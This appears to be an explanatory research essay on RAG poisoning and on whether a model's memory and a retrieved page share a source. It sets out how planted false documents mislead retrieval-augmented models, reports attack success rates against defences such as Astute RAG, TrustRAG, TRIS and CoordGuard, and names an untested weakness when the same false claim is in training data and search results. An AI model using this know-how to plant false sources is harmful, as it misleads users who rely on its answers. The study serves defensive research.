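Philosophers discuss the general question as the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that, other things equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Some claimed to have proved it, but Hartmann and Bovens (2001) later showed in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* that positive results from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more than those from several. They modelled an unreliable instrument as a randomizer, which gives a positive result with a fixed probability whatever the facts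 are. If one instrument keeps giving the same result, it is probably not a randomizer, so each of its results becomes more credible.

By the same reasoning, if a model with search off gives 1911 all ten times it is asked, it probably isn't making up a year on the spot. But this can't show that the text it learned from was right, because a wrong page and its copies give the same wrong year every time.

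Claveau (2013) treated unreliable sources as systematically biased instead of random. The variety-of-evidence thesis then held when he compared fully independent sources with fully dependent ones, but it still failed in some cases with degrees of independence in between. In Claveau and Grenier's later model, from *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a source is either reliable or biased towards one answer. When two reports test the same consequence of a hypothesis and share the same reliability, the second adds nothing. In their numerical example, the first report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, and the second leaves it unchanged.

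In the same example, suppose one source reports two different consequences of the hypothesis, each of which would appear only 33% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 1% if it were false. The first report again raises the probability to 79%, but the second lowers it to 67%, because two such rare findings from one source suggest that it reports positive results regardless of the facts. A website on which every obscure detail supports the same conclusion might deserve similar suspicion.

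Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable instrument in the earlier models gives no relevant information, and it models unreliability differently.

These exceptions matter less for the bridge than the criticism of the thesis might suggest, because memory and the page are reports on the same point, the opening year. Claveau and Grenier found that, for such reports, more independence could weaken the evidence only if a source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. A user who trusted a page that little would have no reason to rely on it.

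### The effective number of sources

Statisticians often summarise dependence in a single number. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If $n$ sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the effective number is

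$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each source has error variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent sources has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the errors cancel less, and the variance is $\sigma^2[1 + (n-1)\rho]/n$. The effective number is the number of independent sources that would give the same variance. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the same result for yes-or-no outcomes. The term $1 + (n-1)\rho$ long predates its use for experts or AI. Kish used it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

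As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches an upper limit of $1/\rho$. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were similarly correlated, the thirteen were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters, and a thousand such forecasters would be worth less than 1.7.

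Language models can be just as redundant. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five were also worth about 1.6 independent models. The paper lists shared training data among the causes of dependence. Asking a second company's chatbot about the bridge may therefore add much less evidence than an independent second opinion would.

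The formula works best for estimates that people average, such as sales forecasts, and it can overstate the value of agreement on a claim that is either true or false. In the bridge example with the strong shared source, the correlation between page and memory across false claims is about 0.47. The formula converts this to 1.36 sources, which counts memory as about a third of a second source. But likelihood ratios multiply, so they should be compared by their logarithms. The logarithm of 1.2 is only 7% of the logarithm of 12, so memory should count as about 7% of a second source.

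*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for a simpler case. In its artificial worlds, each report on a yes-or-no question is right 65% of the time, and several reports can come from one source. The table shows the value of three matching reports from one source, measured in independent reports.

| Correlation between the reports | Exact value | Value from the formula |
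|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula is a decent approximation here, though it overstates the value in both intermediate cases. The table also shows that counting each source only once, a common remedy for double counting, is right for exact copies but discards evidence when the reports are partly independent.

### How language models combine the evidence

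The user often doesn't do this calculation, because the model reads the page and writes a single answer. Shao and colleagues tested whether telling models to count each source once improves their judgement. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 worlds, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's judgement worse when the reports were independent and better when they were exact copies. The right instruction depends on how dependent the sources are, which the prompts in this experiment stated but ordinary web pages don't.

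Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how an outside suggestion changes a model's initial answer. By Bayes' rule, the model's initial confidence in that answer should count once, as the starting odds, and the suggestion should be weighted only by the reliability of its source. In arithmetic tests, the models gave their initial confidence only 20% to 65% of the weight it should have had, so outside suggestions generally influenced their answers too much.

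Across twelve models and more than ten million trials, however, the models were more likely to adopt an outside answer if they already assigned it a high probability. An outside error lowered their accuracy more when it matched a mistake they tended to make than when it was random. The tests covered calculation, logic and scientific problems, so the effect may differ in size for facts on web pages. If the pattern holds there, a model that learned 1911 from a false page will be more likely to accept that year when a search returns the page than to accept a wrong year it didn't see in training.

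## Defences that check retrieved text against the model's memory

Some defences against planted pages have the model write down relevant information from its memory before it decides which search results to use. If that information is correct, a false page will usually contradict it, and the conflict can expose the page. But if the model learned the false claim in training, the same check favours the planted page and counts against correct ones.

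### Astute RAG

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) checks retrieved text against the model's memory to cope with search results that are irrelevant, misleading or malicious. The method uses only prompts, so a developer can add it to an existing model without retraining.

The model first receives only the question and writes a short passage answering it from memory. The prompt calls for accurate information and allows the model to reply "I don't know" instead. With a limit of one passage per question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 0.69, so about three questions in ten had no remembered passage to compare with the search results.

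Next, the software adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external retrieval. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict, and drops irrelevant ones. It then proposes an answer for each group, rates its confidence in each by how credible the passages are and how well they agree, and picks the best-supported answer.

The confidence-rating step assumes that the model's memory and the retrieved page don't share a source. Wang and colleagues describe memory as reflecting a consensus from extensive training data, and they expect memory and retrieved text to confirm each other. In one example, the model remembers that Jack Nicholson won the best-actor Oscar in the year *Titanic* was nominated. One retrieved page gives the same answer, and the model rates it at 100% confidence, citing "Consistent information from memory and a reliable external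 source". The answer is correct, but the procedure doesn't check whether the model learned it from that page.

Suppose a search about the bridge returns the history site, which gives 1911, and a county record with the right year. If the model learned 1911 from the history site, its remembered passage and that site form one group and the county record forms another. The memory check then makes 1911 seem to have twice the support of the right year, even though the search returned one page for each.

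A correction could run into the same problem. If the town's historian fixes the page after the model's training cutoff, the model's memory still contains 1911, but the search returns the right year. A check that gives memory priority might then reject the corrected page.

Astute RAG works well on ordinary search results. Wang and colleagues collected 1,042 questions with ten Google results for each. Claude answered 54.5% correctly from memory alone, 55.5% with ordinary RAG and 61.7% with Astute RAG. In 19.2% of cases, its answers with and without retrieval conflicted and one of them was right. The answer from memory was the right one in 47.4% of these conflicts, which is a good reason to consult memory. Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of them.

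### TrustRAG and TRIS

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts with a filter that doesn't use the model's memory. The filter sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters by meaning and looks for a cluster whose documents are suspiciously alike, because several planted documents about one question tend to resemble each other more than genuine ones do. A single planted document has no others to cluster with, so TrustRAG leaves such cases to the next stage by design.

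That stage resembles Astute RAG. The model writes fewer than 50 words from memory, or says that it doesn't know. It then combines this text with the remaining documents, leaving out irrelevant and conflicting ones and prioritizing the most consistent. Finally, it uses the combined information and its own remembered text to give the best answer it can. The last prompt includes a warning that the external information "may not be trustworthy" but no such warning about memory. In this step, TrustRAG assumes that the planted text never reached the training data.

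Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG by adding false documents to the collection it searches. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave the attacker's answer to questions from Natural Questions when it read five retrieved documents. RobustRAG compares retrieved documents with one another.

| False documents added per question | No defence | RobustRAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG |
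|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 29% | 2% |

With one false document, TrustRAG's clustering filter alone left the attack success rate at 50%, and the memory stage reduced it to 9%. TrustRAG therefore depends most on memory when only one page is planted.

With five false documents, TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 2% for the undefended system. Few genuine documents could have been among the five retrieved, so most of those correct answers probably came from Llama's memory. Even without any documents, Llama answered 70% of the questions correctly.

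*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), a newer defence, also has the model answer without documents first. The model then summarises each document's claim and judges whether it is compatible with the remembered answer, contradicts it, or is uncertain. TRIS drops a document only if the contradiction is strong and the document shows no sign of a legitimate update, so it might keep the historian's correction if the page mentions that the year has changed. But a document that agrees with the model's memory always passes this check, so a false page that the model trained on would pass too.

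### Comparing retrieved documents with one another

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG work without a remembered answer from the model. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers (*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, 2024). A few bad passages can affect only a few of the answers, which allows a mathematical guarantee of robustness under certain conditions.

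*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which the model answers from each document alone and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, taking the documents' search rank into account.

A source shared by the model's memory and a page can't directly bias these comparisons, but memory can still influence the separate answers. Wang and colleagues found that roughly 70% of the passages retrieved from Google didn't directly contain the answer. If a model given such a passage answers 1911 from memory, the comparison counts that as another vote for 1911. Prompting the model to abstain when a passage lacks the answer should reduce this.

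Comparing documents also requires that the documents be independent. Four newspapers that copied the history site would count as four votes for 1911, against one vote for the right year from a county record.

In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, released in October 2026, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) tested what happens when planted passages outnumber genuine ones. For each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, they wrote three passages that supported the same false answer in different words. These competed with genuine passages for five places in the input of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. At least one planted passage reached the input for 94.1% of the questions, and all three did for 52.9%.

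When the undefended model read at least one planted passage, it gave the false answer 57.6% of the time. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG lowered this only to 51.2%, and they reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6% when there was no attack. The two defences gave identical results in this setup, which used short answers. Their failure rate rose with the number of planted passages the model read, from 22.8% with one to 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three.

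Two passages out of five could be the largest group that agreed, even without being a majority, because the genuine passages often led to inconsistent answers. Copies of an honest mistake could also form the largest group when the other results are irrelevant.

The researchers inserted their passages directly into the list of candidates for the final ranking, which probably makes planted majorities look more common than they would be in practice. When they put the passages into the searchable collection instead, planted majorities fell from 52.9% to 19.9%. In cases where a planted passage got through, the failure rate was still 41.7% with the two defences, compared with 51.3% without a defence.

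Li, Guo and Xu also propose an alternative, CoordGuard, which treats a group of passages unusually similar to each other and to the question as a warning sign. Removing such a group whenever one exists cut attack success from 57.6% to 16.7%. The rate was 13.8% on questions the model couldn't answer from memory, so CoordGuard can help where a memory check is of little use.

However, CoordGuard lowered accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 19.2%, because genuine pages about the same event also resemble each other. A version that acts only on extreme cases kept accuracy at 31.5%, but attack success rose to 33.1%. CoordGuard also works less well against a single planted passage, and it doesn't examine the model's memory, so it can't detect when a retrieved page and that memory share a source.

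### What the tests leave out

The tests of these defences differ in where the false text came from, and this determines whether they can say anything about shared sources.

| Test | Source of misleading text | Could the model have trained on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Astute RAG | Ordinary Google results | Yes, but the test didn't measure this |
| TrustRAG | New documents in the search collection | No |
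| TRIS | New documents in the search collection | No |
| RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and CoordGuard, as tested by Li, Guo and Xu | New passages, added at retrieval | No |

In the tests with planted text, the researchers wrote the false documents after the models had finished training, so the planted text could not have reached the models' memory. The results therefore show how the defences perform when memory is clean, but not how they perform when the model has trained on the same false page. Bin Munir and colleagues are more explicit about this limit than most, listing poisoning of the training data among the attacks they don't cover.

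In one test, Li, Guo and Xu kept the questions and genuine passages fixed and varied only the number of planted passages. With no planted passages, the model still gave the attacker's chosen answer in 6.4% of cases. The researchers had used the same model to invent plausible false answers, so some of these were probably mistakes it already tended to make. Others may have come from the genuine passages. Separate results for those questions would show whether defences do worse when the attacker's claim matches an error the model already makes.

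Astute RAG's benchmark could be a more natural test, because Claude may have trained on some of the inaccurate pages that Google returned. Wang and colleagues report results for questions where memory and ordinary RAG were both wrong, but not how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

No published experiment seems to have tested one of these defences with the same false claim in both the model's training data and its retrieved pages. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 works published up to April 2026 but excluded attacks confined to a model's parameters, so it can't settle whether such an experiment exists. It includes TrojanRAG, which tampers with both the retriever and the retrieved text, but that attack changes which documents are retrieved rather than teaching the answering model a false fact.

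The missing experiment would compare four cases, with an invented claim in the training data only, in the retrieved documents only, in both, or in neither. Researchers could run it on an open model and a private document collection without publishing anything false. If a defence worked when the claim was only in the retrieved documents but failed when it was in both, the difference would measure how much the defence depends on the model not having been trained on the claim.

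The nearest parallel uses a second document collection in place of the model's memory. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, compared 432 RAG configurations, some with a second copy of the collection. Adding the second collection pushed the planted passage down the results by an average of 1.7 places, but poisoning both collections moved it back up by 1.6. The second collection therefore gave almost no protection in the ranking once it contained the same kind of false text.

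### Why a memory check is still useful

Defenders can reasonably reply that most planted claims never reach a model's memory, because few get into the training corpus, claims that appear there only once tend to fade, and some pages are too new to be included. In all these cases, it is right to test a defence using a model that has not memorised the planted claim.

The TrustRAG results show how much this could matter. Suppose a share $s$ of planted claims has reached the model's memory, every one of those gets past the defence, and the rest succeed at TrustRAG's 9% rate for a single false document. Overall attack success is then

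$$0.09(1-s) + s$$

The rate is 9.9% if 1% of the claims have reached memory and 18.1% if 10% have. Both are far below the 73% without a defence. A memory check can therefore be worth having even if it always fails on claims that have reached memory through shared sources.

The memory check can also help against attackers who know about it. Bin Munir and colleagues tested attackers who knew the general design of TRIS but not its settings. Turning on the memory check lowered attack success from 32% to 15% on Natural Questions and raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. The check also added 16 to 19 seconds per question, which would be too slow for many search products.

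How well the check works depends on how much the model knows. In the tests by Li, Guo and Xu, Qwen answered only 15.5% of the questions correctly without documents. In the same tests, TrustRAG's memory stage lowered attack success only from 31.3% to 27.0%, and lowered accuracy without an attack from 29.9% to 21.7%. The much better results in TrustRAG's own tests are probably due largely to Llama's knowledge of the answers, although the questions and attacks also differed.

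Obscure subjects are therefore difficult for two reasons. The model often has no correct answer in memory to compare with a false page, and when its memory does contain a claim, that claim may have come from the same few pages that the search returns. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude answered 82.0% of general trivia questions correctly from memory, but only 29.8% of questions from PopQA, a dataset about less well-known subjects. A memory check would probably work well for the opening year of the Golden Gate Bridge. For the small town's bridge, it would usually find nothing, and a match would be weak evidence that the page is correct.

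The formula's average also doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose the claim and keep it online for years. Xu and colleagues found that few RAG defences are tested against attackers who know how the defence works, so we can learn little about this case from results against a fixed attack.

Most of these tests used small models or models from 2024 or earlier. Current leading models memorise more, which should make clean memory more useful as a check but could also make them more likely to memorise a false page.

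### Looking up a page's history

A system could handle agreement between the model's memory and a retrieved page more carefully if it could detect whether the two share a source. One way to investigate is to look up the page in Common Crawl's public index, which lists each capture's date, whether the fetch succeeded, and where the copy is stored. A user could open a copy of the bridge page captured before the model's training cutoff and see whether it already gave 1911.

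If it did, the page may be a shared source. The capture doesn't prove this, because filters remove most pages and the model may have learned the year elsewhere, but it does mean the user shouldn't treat the model's agreement as independent without better evidence.

A page that did not give the year until after the cutoff may still have copied it from an older page or a chatbot, and a page missing from the index may still be in a company's training data. The lookup takes little enough effort to use routinely, but its warnings are much more reliable than its all-clears.

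### Tracing an answer to the training text

When a model's training data is public, software can search it directly. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. A prebuilt index of that data makes the search fast enough to use while reading an answer.

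If OLMoTrace found a distinctive sentence from the bridge page in the training data, and a search also returned that page, a user would have direct evidence that the text was available through both training and search. She could also see whether the sentence occurred in one document or in dozens of copies.

The search wouldn't prove that the model learned the year from those documents. It works best for long, unusual passages, but a fact such as "the bridge opened in 1911" is short and could refer to many bridges. The model's output may also word the fact in a way that appears nowhere in the training data. Stolfo's search by meaning can find some of these paraphrases, but it makes mistakes.

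Closed training data is a bigger obstacle, because outsiders can't trace a ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answer this way. They can search open corpora such as FineWeb as a substitute. A match shows that the text was available to anyone training on similar data, but if they find no match, they learn little about what a closed model trained on.

### Looking for shared mistakes

Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava (2009) developed a way to detect copying by comparing the values that different sources give for the same facts, such as the opening years of many bridges, so it doesn't depend on wording. A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct value.

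A simplified version shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each source is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of $n$ false values. If one source copies a share $c$ of its values from the other, a matching mistake multiplies the odds of copying by

$$\frac{c\varepsilon + (1-c)\varepsilon^2/n}{\varepsilon^2/n} = \frac{cn}{\varepsilon} + (1-c)$$

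With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $n = 10$ and $c = 0.8$, one shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, and two multiply them by about 1,600. A matching correct value multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5.

The method can start without a complete list of correct values. It estimates which values are true, then uses the disagreements and shared errors to estimate which sources copied from which others. It gives copied values less weight, so that ten copies of a mistake don't count as ten separate confirmations, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

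Nobody seems to have tested the method on a chatbot's memory, but the same idea applies. Suppose the history site gives opening dates for 50 local structures, and town records show that three are wrong. A researcher could ask the model for all 50 dates with search off. If it repeated two of the site's three mistakes, the model probably learned those dates from the site or from pages with the same origin. Paraphrasing and translation wouldn't hide the shared mistakes, because the method compares only the dates.

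One page with one claim provides too little data for this, and a careful attacker might surround a false claim with accurate ones. The model may also know too few of the other dates for a useful comparison. Popular misconceptions are also a problem because many people make the same mistake independently. If there were only one plausible wrong answer, the factor in the example would fall from about 40 to 4.2.

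AI companies could detect overlap between retrieved pages and training data much better than outsiders because they hold both. A company could search its training data for the retrieved text and for similar passages about the same claim, then give the model's agreement less weight when it finds a match. The search would still miss some paraphrases, and a company whose product uses another company's model might not know what text that model was trained on.
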